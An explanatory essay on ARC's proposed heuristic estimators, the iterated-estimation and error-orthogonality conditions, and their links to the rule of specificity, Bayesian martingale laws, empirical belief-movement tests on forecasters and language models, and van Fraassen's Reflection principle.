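# Iterated estimation and error orthogonality: should a heuristic estimator be able to predict its own errors?

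## What are a heuristic estimator and the rule of specificity?

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced it and listed properties that a good estimator should have. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, and expressed this as two conditions. Iterated estimation requires the estimator's present estimate to equal its estimate of its own better-informed estimate. Error orthogonality requires its errors to be uncorrelated with the information it already has.

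Logicians and philosophers of probability have an older rule for a related problem. When two estimates of the same thing conflict, the rule of specificity is to prefer the one that takes account of more detailed information. Both this rule and ARC's conditions concern moving from less information to more, which raises the question of whether the conditions are a formal version of the rule.

### Heuristic arguments

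A heuristic argument is a formal piece of reasoning, or a partial computation, that supports an estimate without proving it, and that later arguments can overturn. The standard example concerns twin primes, pairs of numbers x and x + 2 that are both prime, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, let alone how many lie below a large number N, but we can estimate the number with a heuristic argument. By the prime number theorem, a random integer x up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the same is true of x + 2. Without information about how the two events are related, we treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. This gives a probability of roughly 1/ln²N that both numbers are prime, and an estimate of N/ln²N twin prime pairs below N.

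The multiplication is the only step that lacks a proof. It relies on what Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a relation. They credit the idea to the mathematician Terence Tao, who described it in a 2012 blog post as a "basic heuristic". Tao also gave an "advanced" heuristic for cases where some correlation is obvious and no other is suspected. In those cases, one should first account for whatever causes the correlation and then assume independence.

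Twin primes need the advanced version. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as an arbitrary one, so the estimate doubles. Corrections for the other primes reduce it. For example, x and x + 2 both avoid being divisible by 3 only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. Independence would give (2/3)², or 4/9, so the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. The same calculation for 5 gives a factor of 15/16, and the factors approach 1 as the primes grow. Their product over all primes above 2 is the twin prime constant, C₂ = 0.660…, so the corrected estimate is 2C₂N/ln²N, about 30% above the first one. Numerical evidence agrees with the corrected estimate. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters as N grows, but mathematicians expect it to be extremely hard to prove.

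The only consecutive integers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. But the original argument applies unchanged to x and x + 1. It yields N/ln²N prime pairs below N and, with a second use of the presumption, infinitely many pairs with probability 1.

Christiano and colleagues explain how a conclusion with probability 1 can be false by separating two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. Under the twin-prime argument, the expected number of pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about one, but finding none or several would not be surprising. The second is defeasibility, the possibility that somebody notices a relation the argument left out. The probabilities in a heuristic argument measure only chance, and the argument about neighbouring integers failed because it left out such a relation.

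The same presumption works outside number theory. Suppose fifteen frictionless balls are placed at random on the left half of a pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. What is the probability that most of them are on the left after twenty seconds? Tracking their joint motion exactly is infeasible, but if we treat the balls as independent, each is by then on either side with probability almost exactly one half, so the answer is also about one half. The presumption also gives an estimate of whether the cryptographic function SHA-256 maps some 256-bit input to a string of 256 zeros. If its output bits behave like independent coin flips, the probability that such an input exists is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

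The presumption of independence also fails on a small logic circuit, though less badly than with neighbouring integers. Christiano and colleagues feed three random bits through a few gates, the last of which returns 1 when the outputs of two AND gates differ. Assuming independence at every step gives each AND gate a 3/8 probability of outputting 1, and the whole circuit a probability of 30/64. The true probability is 1/4. The estimate is wrong because the two AND gates share an input, so their outputs are not independent.

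It is uncertain how much of mathematics such arguments can reach. The ARC researchers looked at a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal standard nothing stops people from finding an argument for whatever they already believe. The lack of a formal standard is the reason for wanting an estimator.

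### From proof verifier to estimator

The corresponding standard for ordinary proofs is a proof verifier, a program that takes a formal statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof is valid. If the proof is invalid, the verifier does not determine whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator, written G, takes a formal expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns a number, G(Y | Π), which is its best guess at the value of Y given those arguments. Like the verifier, it does not search for arguments itself, so its output can be only as sophisticated as its input.

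Unlike the verifier, G always returns an estimate, even when Π is empty. It also takes a set of arguments, whereas the verifier needs only one proof, because a single heuristic argument doesn't settle a question the way a valid proof does. If Alice has a reason to think a claim is true and Bob has a reason to think it is false, G has to combine the two reasons.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in such an algorithm because of neural networks. According to its *Research update*, proving tight bounds on the interesting behaviour of a large network is probably out of reach, while methods that depend on human understanding fail where no compact explanation exists. Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, therefore placed heuristic arguments somewhere between proofs and these methods, as arguments that a machine could check but that would not have to provide certainty. Defining G is still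 a mathematical problem, and the requirements on G do not refer to networks.

The 2022 paper listed six requirements and stated four of them formally. It began with these three.

- Correct constants: if Y is simply a number c, then G(c | Π) = c for every Π. The condition covers numbers and not calculations, so G(2 | Π) must be 2 while G(2 · 2 | Π) need not be 4.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π), for any expressions X and Y and any numbers a and b.
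- Respect for proofs: anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π. Together with the other two conditions, this makes G obey any proved upper or lower bound.

One simple algorithm that fails them takes proofs of upper and lower bounds as its arguments and estimates the midpoint between the best bounds so far. Suppose that A and B are each either 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The product AB is also 0 or 1, so the algorithm estimates AB as 1/2, whereas a sensible guess is 1/4. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four products always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2, so the algorithm is not even linear.

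The last three requirements were that repeating or reordering arguments should not change the estimate, that irrelevant arguments should not change it either, and that G should apply the presumption of independence wherever Π gives no reason to connect two quantities. The last two were informal because nobody had defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to connect". Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six requirements.

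### The sum of twenty digits

The 2024 paper gives a simple example of how G should behave. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Y is a fixed number that anyone can work out with a calculator. A mathematician who has not done so has no reason to favour any digit from 0 to 9, so she expects an average of 4.5 for each of the twenty digits and 90 for their sum. The estimator should likewise give G(Y | ∅) = 90, where ∅ is the empty set of arguments.

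Let π₁₀₁ be a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, for example by checking that 101 lies between 10.049875² and 10.049876². This proof gives no information about the other 19 digits, so the estimate becomes 5 + 19 · 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth digits of √102, √103 and √104 are 4, 1 and 9, and as G receives their proofs, the estimate changes to 90, then 86.5, then 91. Once G has all twenty proofs, its estimate is the exact answer, 78.

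An argument can be useful without determining a digit exactly. For example, someone might show only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, which leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8 as candidates for the sixth decimal place. Christiano and colleagues would have G treat these four digits as equally likely. The average of the digits is 6.5, so the estimate of the sum becomes 92.

The first guess of 90 missed the truth by 12, an ordinary error given that the sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 13. Perhaps more surprisingly, π₁₀₁ made the estimate worse, moving it from 90 to 90.5 when the true value was 78, even though the proof is correct. Because this can happen, the 2022 paper did not require that every new argument bring the estimate closer to the truth, appealing as that property is. Even an ideal reasoner cannot meet that requirement, since a true fact about one part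 of a sum can make the estimate of the whole less accurate, and someone who wants to mislead can usually select facts that do so.

Requiring every new argument to improve the estimate is too much, but the four formal requirements don't settle what to require instead. Correct constants, linearity and respect for proofs each constrain the estimates that G makes under a single set of arguments, and the rule about repetition and order requires only that the same set always give the same estimate. None of them determines how G(Y | ∅) should relate to G(Y | π₁₀₁). For example, an estimator could meet all four requirements while estimating every digit at 4.5 at the start and, as soon as it has a proof about any one digit, estimating each of the others at 4.8. Whichever digit the first proof reveals, the estimate for the sum of the other nineteen will rise from 85.5 to 91.2, and anyone who knows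 the algorithm can predict this. The informal requirement about irrelevant arguments would exclude this estimator if we had a definition of irrelevance.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a condition that catches this kind of fault directly. They modeled it on a Bayesian reasoner, who holds degrees of belief and revises them by the rules of probability. Such a reasoner cannot predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she would already have made it. By analogy, they proposed that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors (the principle of unpredictable errors). In the digit example, the estimator's best guess at what it will estimate after reading π₁₀₁ should be 90, its current estimate.

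### Specificity

The principle limits how an estimate may change when information is added. Specificity is a rule from the study of defeasible reasoning for choosing between conclusions that rest on different amounts of information. Reasoning is defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so further information can defeat it. The standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, is a bird named Tweety. Birds usually fly, so someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies. They withdraw that inference if they then hear that Tweety is a penguin.

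A person does this without effort, but a formal system needs a rule for it. The defaults "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" both apply to Tweety, and they conflict. Every penguin is a bird but most birds are not penguins, so the penguin default is more specific and takes priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* states that when defaults conflict, the one with the more specific antecedent, or "if" part, takes priority. The rule applies only when there is a conflict. No default about penguins contradicts "birds have wings", so the system can still conclude that Tweety has wings.

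Several of the best-known systems of the 1980s do not contain the rule. In Ray Reiter's default logic, a default may apply whenever its conclusion is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts. Whichever of the bird and penguin defaults applies first blocks the other, so the system allows two complete sets of beliefs, one of which includes a flying penguin, and gives no reason to choose either. John McCarthy's circumscription assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. But if Tweety the penguin flies, he is an abnormal penguin, and if he doesn't, he is an abnormal bird. The basic version of the system counts these abnormalities as equal. One can add priorities by hand, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this ad hoc.

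Judea Pearl, and separately Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor, arrived at a system in which specificity follows from the other rules. It belongs to a family of logics in which a default means that some conditional probability is very high. This reading favours the default about penguins over the one about birds. Suppose 99% of birds fly and 99% of penguins do not. Then penguins can make up at most slightly more than 1% of birds, since otherwise too many birds would be flightless. Both defaults are true, but the first has little bearing on such a rare kind of bird.

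John Pollock, whose theory of reasons and their defeaters shaped the philosophical side of the field, rejected the rule as a general way to resolve conflicts between reasons and accepted it only for inferences from statistics. If most As are Bs, but most things that are both A and C are not Bs, and we know that an individual is both A and C, then the second generalization takes priority, given suitable restrictions on the properties involved.

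The rule has its longest history in the area covered by Pollock's exception. Philosophers of probability ask which group's frequency should serve as the estimate for a single case, and they call that group a reference class. A forty-year-old man who smokes belongs to the classes of men, forty-year-old men and forty-year-old smokers, and the share who live to eighty differs from one class to the next. According to Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, Hans Reichenbach's answer was to use the most specific class for which one has a warranted and reasonably precise frequency.

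The proviso about having a frequency matters because the narrowest class contains only the man himself, and its frequency is what we are trying to estimate. Often there is also no single narrowest class with usable figures. We may have good statistics for smokers and for diabetics, but none for people who are both. Neither class contains the other, so specificity does not rank them. Philosophers after Reichenbach have widely held that no inference is possible in such cases, though Thorn disputes this. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem also arises when probability is not defined as frequency. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that predicting many individual cases at once reduces the problem.

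Rudolf Carnap was concerned with probability as the degree to which a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis. In this sense, the same hypothesis has many probabilities, one for each body of evidence, and all of them are correct. Carnap's requirement of total evidence, from 1950, is that a person's beliefs should be guided by the probability relative to all the relevant evidence available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes that he counted this requirement as part of the methodology of induction, which makes it a rule for applying inductive logic and not a theorem within it. Someone who knows that Tweety is a penguin, but judges whether Tweety can fly from the frequency for birds in general, violates the requirement by ignoring relevant evidence.

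A heuristic estimator faces both the easy and the hard version of this problem. In the easy version, the estimate of 90 for the digit sum uses no arguments and the estimate of 90.5 uses π₁₀₁, so the rule of specificity favors 90.5. In the hard version, one person has only π₁₀₁ and estimates 90.5, while another has only π₁₀₄, the proof that the sixth digit of √104 is 9, and estimates 94.5. Neither is better informed than the other, as with the smokers and the diabetics. Given both proofs, the right estimate is 5 + 9 + 18 · 4.5 = 95, which is higher than either estimate, so no average of the two could produce it. The answer is plain here because the quantity is a sum, but nobody has a general method for arbitrary expressions and arguments. It is not even clear how to define "more specific" for two overlapping computations. A condition on the estimates themselves would avoid the need for that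 definition, since it would depend only on the numbers that G returns and on which sets of arguments contain which. A ban on predictable errors is such a condition, and it might serve the purpose for which logicians and philosophers wanted specificity.

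## Why can a Bayesian not predict which way evidence will move an estimate?

A Bayesian estimates an uncertain quantity by averaging over the possibilities she has not ruled out, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. New evidence will rule out some of these possibilities, and her new estimate will be the weighted average over the rest. She can work out in advance what her estimate would become for each piece of evidence she might see. If she averages these future estimates, weighting each by the probability of the evidence that would lead to it, she gets her present estimate back, so the possible increases and decreases cancel out. ARC modeled its two conditions on two theorems that make this precise, the law of iterated expectations and the projection law.

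### The best guess from partial information

Suppose someone rolls a fair die where we cannot see it, and let Y be the number it shows. With no information, the average over the six outcomes is 3.5. If we learn that the roll is high (4, 5 or 6), the average becomes 5, and if we learn that it is low, the average becomes 2. Each of these averages is the conditional expectation of Y given the information we have, which is the probability-weighted average of Y over the outcomes that fit that information.

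The average of the remaining outcomes, m, is the best guess in the sense that it has the smallest expected squared error. Guessing some other number g adds (m − g)² to that error, so once we know that the roll is high, no guess does better than 5. Other penalties can favour other guesses. For example, the median minimises the expected absolute error.

When there are finitely many outcomes, we can represent information as a way of sorting them into groups. The observer learns which group contains the true outcome and nothing more. Write H for the information and E[Y | H] for the conditional expectation. Until the observer learns her group, E[Y | H] is itself an uncertain quantity, so it has an expected value too. Now let H′ be less detailed information, meaning that every group in H lies inside a single group in H′. The law of iterated expectations states that

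E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′].

For the die, H′ could be whether the roll is high or low, and H could add whether it is a six. Someone who knows only that the roll is high estimates 5. When she finds out whether it is a six, her estimate will go up to 6 with probability 1/3 or down to 4.5 with probability 2/3, so the expected value of her new estimate is 5.

The proof for the finite case only requires regrouping a sum. Let C be a group in H′, made up of the groups D₁, D₂ and so on in H. The average of Y over Dⱼ is the sum of P(ω)Y(ω) over the outcomes ω in Dⱼ, divided by P(Dⱼ). Someone who knows only that the outcome is in C gives Dⱼ a probability of P(Dⱼ)/P(C). Multiplying the average by this probability cancels P(Dⱼ) and leaves the sum over Dⱼ divided by P(C). Adding these up for all the groups in C gives the sum over C divided by P(C), which is E[Y | C].

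### Errors that no available information predicts

An estimate can have an average error of zero and still be a poor use of the available information. Suppose an observer knows whether a die roll is high (4 to 6) or low (1 to 3) but guesses 3.5 anyway. Her guess is too low by 1.5 on average when the roll is high and too high by 1.5 on average when it is low, so her errors average out to zero. But she could predict from what she knows whether her guess is too high or too low.

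A stronger theorem excludes this for conditional expectations. It has no standard name, and Christiano and colleagues call it the projection law. For any two quantities X and Y with finite variance,

E[(Y − E[Y | H]) · E[X | H] | H′] = 0.

The first factor is the error in the observer's estimate of Y after she learns H, and the second is her estimate of any other quantity X from the same information. Their product averages zero, so her estimate of X does not help predict the error in her estimate of Y.

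Within any group D in H, E[X | H] is a single number, x. The error averages zero within D because E[Y | H] is the average of Y there, so the product of x and the error also averages zero. This is true of every group in H, so it is also true of the average over all the groups inside any group in H′. The proof doesn't require x to be an estimate, so the law holds for any number that the observer can compute from H.

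Setting X = 1 recovers the law of iterated expectations. The expected value of 1 is always 1, so the second factor disappears and leaves E[Y − E[Y | H] | H′] = 0. Moving the second term to the other side gives E[Y | H′] = E[E[Y | H] | H′].

The name "projection law" comes from geometry. We can treat uncertain quantities with finite variance as vectors, and call two of them perpendicular when their product averages zero. The quantities that an observer can compute from H form a subspace, and E[Y | H] is the point in it closest to Y. A textbook chapter, *Disaggregating Regressor Effects*, uses this picture in a short proof of the law of iterated expectations. If we drop a perpendicular from a point in a room to the floor, and then another from there to a line on the floor, we reach the same place as if we had dropped a perpendicular from the original point directly to the line.

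The geometry also gives a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The error of the less-informed estimate is the error of the better-informed one plus the revision between them:

Y − E[Y | H′] = (Y − E[Y | H]) + (E[Y | H] − E[Y | H′]).

When we square both sides and take expected values, the right-hand side includes twice the average product of the two brackets. The second bracket depends only on information in H, so by the projection law this product averages zero. What remains is

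E[(Y − E[Y | H′])²] = E[(Y − E[Y | H])²] + E[(E[Y | H] − E[Y | H′])²].

A Bayesian's expected squared error before seeing the evidence equals the expected squared error after seeing it plus the expected squared revision of the estimate. More information therefore never increases the expected squared error, though the error can still grow in a particular case, as it did with the proof about √101. Whether a heuristic estimator has a similar guarantee depends on what else we require of it.

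### A coin of unknown bias

Christiano and colleagues illustrate subjective probability with a coin whose bias θ (its probability of landing heads) is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. We can use the same coin to check the identity. Before any flips, the best estimate of θ is 1/2, and its expected squared error is the variance of the uniform distribution, 1/12.

If one flip of the coin lands heads, the probability density at each value of θ is reweighted in proportion to θ, so it changes from 1 to 2θ. The new estimate is the integral of θ · 2θ from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The expected squared error is the integral of θ² · 2θ minus the square of 2/3, or 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18. By symmetry, tails gives an estimate of 1/3 with the same expected squared error. Either way the estimate moves by 1/6, so the squared revision is 1/36. The original expected squared error of 1/12 equals 1/18 + 1/36,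 as the identity requires.

The two possible estimates, 2/3 and 1/3, are equally likely, so they average 1/2, the estimate before the flip. If we keep flipping, the expected value of the next estimate is always the current estimate. This is called the martingale property, and by the law of iterated expectations, a Bayesian's successive estimates of any fixed quantity have it. Philosophers have debated a related requirement, called reflection, as a norm for rational belief.

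The martingale property means that a Bayesian expects her next revision to be zero on average. She can still often predict whether a rise or a fall is more likely, although people often describe the property as ruling this out. After one head, the probability that the next flip is also heads is 2/3. Heads would raise the estimate from 2/3 to 3/4, and tails would lower it to 1/2. A rise is therefore twice as likely as a fall, but a fall would be twice as large, so the expected change is zero.

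*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a starker example, in which a politician will win an election unless he commits a gaffe first. If the chance of a gaffe is 10% a day and three days remain, the probability that he wins is 0.9³, or 72.9%. Tomorrow that probability will very likely be higher, because there is a 90% chance that he gets through the day and it rises to 81%. But there is also a 10% chance that it falls to zero, so its average tomorrow is still 72.9%.

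She can also predict how much her estimate will move. Before the first coin flip, she knows that her estimate of θ will change by 1/6. After n flips the expected squared error is 1/(6(n + 2)), so she can expect ten flips to reduce it from 1/12 to 1/72. A mathematician who is about to read a proof of one digit in the digit sum expects her estimate to move by 2.5 on average, but has no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall.

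All these averages use the reasoner's own probabilities. A friend who knows that θ is 0.9 expects the estimate after one flip to be 0.9 · 2/3 + 0.1 · 1/3, or about 0.63, and so can predict that it will tend to rise from 1/2. The reasoner has made no mistake, because they don't have the friend's information. But the dependence on the reasoner's probabilities complicates any test on real data, because real data are not drawn from the reasoner's prior. Such a test measures whether someone's revisions were in fact predictable, so a perfect Bayesian with a bad prior could fail it.

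### Forecasters, algorithms and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin turned the Pythagorean identity into a test that applies to a series of probabilities for a yes-or-no event and does not require knowing what evidence a person saw. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. This is also the expected squared error of p as an estimate of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the series runs until the outcome is known, expected movement is p(1 − p) for the initial p, whatever evidence arrives.

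The probability that two fair coin flips both land heads starts at 1/4, so its total movement should average 1/4 · 3/4 = 3/16. If the first flip is tails, the probability falls to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If the first flip is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16.

A person who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain therefore moves too much for a Bayesian. A single series of estimates can sometimes show this. If the series starts at 1/2 and ends when the outcome is known, a Bayesian's movement, the sum of the squared changes, has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69. No comparable test can detect too little movement in one series, because a Bayesian's estimate can rise in many tiny steps, as when a politician avoids gaffes day after day, and its movement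 is then close to zero.

The test also relies on probabilities having a fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin show that for estimates of a quantity without a fixed scale, any series can be likely for a Bayesian under some assumptions about the evidence. An estimate that jumps between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times looks absurd for a quantity that must be 0 or 1, but could be ordinary for one that might be 1,000 or −1,000. Judging such a series also requires knowing the variance.

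Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data. In the table, a ratio of 1 means movement matched the reduction in uncertainty. The figures are from their working paper, and the journal version appeared in 2021.

| Source of probabilities | Observations | Events | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs baseball algorithm, 2006–2010 | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.931 |
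| Betfair betting market, 2006–2014 | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.046 |

The forecasters were 3,408 people who gave and updated probabilities for geopolitical events. They chose their own questions, and their pay did not depend on accuracy. On average, their estimates moved 20% more than a Bayesian's would have. Random noise in their reports would also increase movement. But to explain the whole excess, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Excess movement also seems to be a trait of individuals. The correlation between forecasters' excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.23 among all forecasters and 0.71 among those who made more assessments than average.

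FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, apparently from how often teams in similar situations won in the past. Its probabilities moved about 7% too little. One possible reason is that the game had changed since the seasons the algorithm learned from. Another is that an algorithm that sorts games only by their current state ignores how they got there, so information that affects its estimate at one moment can be lost at the next.

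Betfair matches people who want to take opposite sides of a bet. Augenblick and Rabin assumed that its odds during sports matches were the market's probabilities, though a price is not a person's belief. The market's ratio was the closest to 1, and removing trades smaller than 1% of the average lowered it to 1.012. But they caution that the market overreacted early in events and underreacted later, and that these errors nearly balanced over whole events.

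Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial market data. If both kinds of evidence are common, the two mistakes can offset each other in an average, so a ratio near 1 is weaker support for Bayesian reasoning than it appears.

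### Mistakes that a martingale test can miss

According to the projection law, the product of the next revision and any quantity the reasoner already knows must average zero. A test of this law needs a specific quantity to multiply the revision by. If p is the present probability and p′ is the next one, movement minus uncertainty reduction over one step equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). Augenblick and Rabin's test therefore multiplies the revision by 2p − 1, which in effect checks whether probabilities tend to drift back towards 1/2. They chose this quantity because it is good at detecting several common biases. But 2p − 1 is zero when p is 1/2, so someone whose probability always went from 1/2 to 3/4 would pass at that step, even though the revision is completely predictable.

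The test also fails to detect ignored evidence. A person who never looks at a certain kind of evidence has the same beliefs as a Bayesian who never received it. At the extreme, a forecaster could answer 50% to every question until the answer is known. Her final jump from 1/2 to 0 or 1 has a squared size of 1/4, exactly the uncertainty it removes, so her ratio is 1, as expected for a Bayesian. Augenblick and Rabin consider this partly a merit of the test, since even a Bayesian can miss something.

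The test is also poor at detecting a wrong prior. Augenblick and Rabin simulated reasoners who updated correctly but started at 60% when the right prior was 50%. The test rejected them only 5–6% of the time, about as often as it would wrongly reject perfect Bayesians.

The martingale property is also different from calibration, which means that events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. Suppose a person gets a series of equally reliable clues about an event and bases her probability only on the latest one. She can be perfectly calibrated, because each probability is right for the clue it uses. But her probability will keep swinging back and forth without her uncertainty falling, so she fails the movement test badly. Conversely, the simulated reasoners with the wrong prior passed the test even though they were not calibrated.

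### Language models

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without retraining, which is known as in-context learning. Several researchers had proposed that this is approximately Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the proposal with a martingale check in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In a drug trial where 50 of 100 patients have finished treatment, a model that has read their results can predict the next patient's outcome straight away, or it can first invent results for some of the remaining patients and then predict. The invented results contain no new information, so over many repetitions the average prediction should be the same either way.

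In the simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues showed models 50 simulated flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and had them continue the sequence. They checked whether the average drifted and whether later changes were correlated with earlier values. They ran the same checks on a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the bias, as in the coin example above. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected for the Bayesian, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three biases. Deviations were more frequent over 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated even in short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on invented patient records written in words.

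Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Longer sequences are weaker evidence for this than short ones, because a model with a small chance of going off track at each step will probably do so eventually, even if it is otherwise close to Bayesian, so the researchers kept most of their checks short. The data were also simple and artificial, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. Even where the models roughly passed the checks, some handled uncertainty badly. With a fair coin and short continuations, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than a Bayesian's as the models saw more flips, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few.

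In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to heuristic arguments, in which the estimate changes because of reasoning rather than new data. They gave six language models forecasting questions, contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. As each model reasoned, a separate model, GPT-4o, read the text and judged how probable the reasoner now considered the claim. Their score is the slope of the line that predicts each change in probability from the probability before it. For a Bayesian, this slope should be zero. A score of 0.1 means that when the starting probability is 10 percentage points higher, the average change in the next reasoning step is 1 point higher.

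When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. The models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The human forecasters did roughly the opposite, since their excess movement came from drifting back towards 1/2. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none was significantly different from zero.

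A positive score shows that the earlier and later probabilities are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. The models may have become too confident as they reasoned, or they may have started out too cautious. He and colleagues favour the first explanation, because in forecasting the combinations with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions. This is only a correlation across combinations, and they did not find it for paper decisions. The judge may also have mistaken firmer wording for firmer belief. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, but each person rated 20 questions or fewer.

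The forecasting results also show that a good martingale score requires little accuracy. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Among models reasoning on their own, a martingale score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question.

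## Should a reasoner trust its own later beliefs?

The theorems about Bayesian estimates assume a reasoner who is sure to revise her beliefs by the rules of probability. But real people forget things, and a persuasive speaker sometimes convinces them of more than the evidence supports. Philosophers have therefore asked whether a person's present beliefs should still agree with the ones she expects to hold later.

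Bas van Fraassen argued in *Belief and the Will* (1984) that they should. He called his principle Reflection. If P₀ is a person's credence (degree of belief) now and P₁ is her credence at some later time, then for any claim A,

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

Under the Reflection principle, if a person supposes that tomorrow morning she will be 80% confident of rain, then on that supposition she should be 80% confident of it now. As Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection* (2009), a person who satisfies the principle treats her future self as an expert.

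She usually doesn't know what she will believe later, but she can average over the possibilities. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up 60% or 20% confident, Reflection requires her to be 40% confident now. The statistician Michael Goldstein argued for this averaged form a year earlier in *The Prevision of a Prevision*, using Bruno de Finetti's word for an expected value. This form corresponds to the law of iterated expectations. Van Fraassen's version is stricter and closer to the projection law, because it requires the later credence to be right on average at each value it might take.

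### The Dutch book

Van Fraassen's 1984 argument was a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow morning she will be 80% confident of rain in the afternoon. Conditional on that, her current confidence in rain is only 60%, so she violates Reflection. A bookmaker who knows these numbers can offer her three bets.

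1. Today he pays her 60 dollars for a ticket that entitles him to 100 dollars from her if it rains. If her confidence tomorrow morning is anything other than 80%, they cancel the sale and she returns the money.
2. Today he also bets her 10 dollars, at even odds, that her confidence tomorrow morning will not be 80%.
3. If her confidence does turn out to be 80%, he sells the ticket back to her for 80 dollars.

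Each bet is fair by her own credences at the time she makes it. If her confidence becomes 80%, she loses 20 dollars on the ticket and wins 10 on the side bet. If it doesn't, the ticket is void and she loses 10 dollars on the side bet. She therefore loses 10 dollars overall in either case, whatever the weather. The bookmaker needed no information that she lacked to arrange this.

The same scheme works against any violation. Let d be the probability she gives to later having credence r in A, and let n be her present credence in A given that she will. Her sure loss is d(r − n) per dollar the ticket pays, here 0.5 · (0.8 − 0.6), or ten cents. If r is lower than n, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet.

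### Drugging, forgetting and persuasion

The best-known counterexample to Reflection comes from David Christensen. In his example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms, and you are certain that you will soon take it. Reflection then requires you to be 99% confident now that you will be able to fly, which is absurd, because taking the drug is no evidence that you will be able to fly.

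A bookmaker can still make a Dutch book against you here. If you think the probability that you can fly is one in a thousand, you will sell for ten cents a ticket that pays 100 dollars if you can fly. After taking the drug, you will buy it back for 99 dollars. You lose 98.90 dollars, even though your present belief is what it should be. The best advice is to avoid the drug or the bookmaker. Changing your present belief about whether you can fly would be a mistake.

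William Talbott's counterexample to Reflection involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti for dinner. Later you will forget this particular meal but remember that you eat spaghetti on about 10% of evenings, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 10%. Under Reflection, your credence should be 10% now, even though you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

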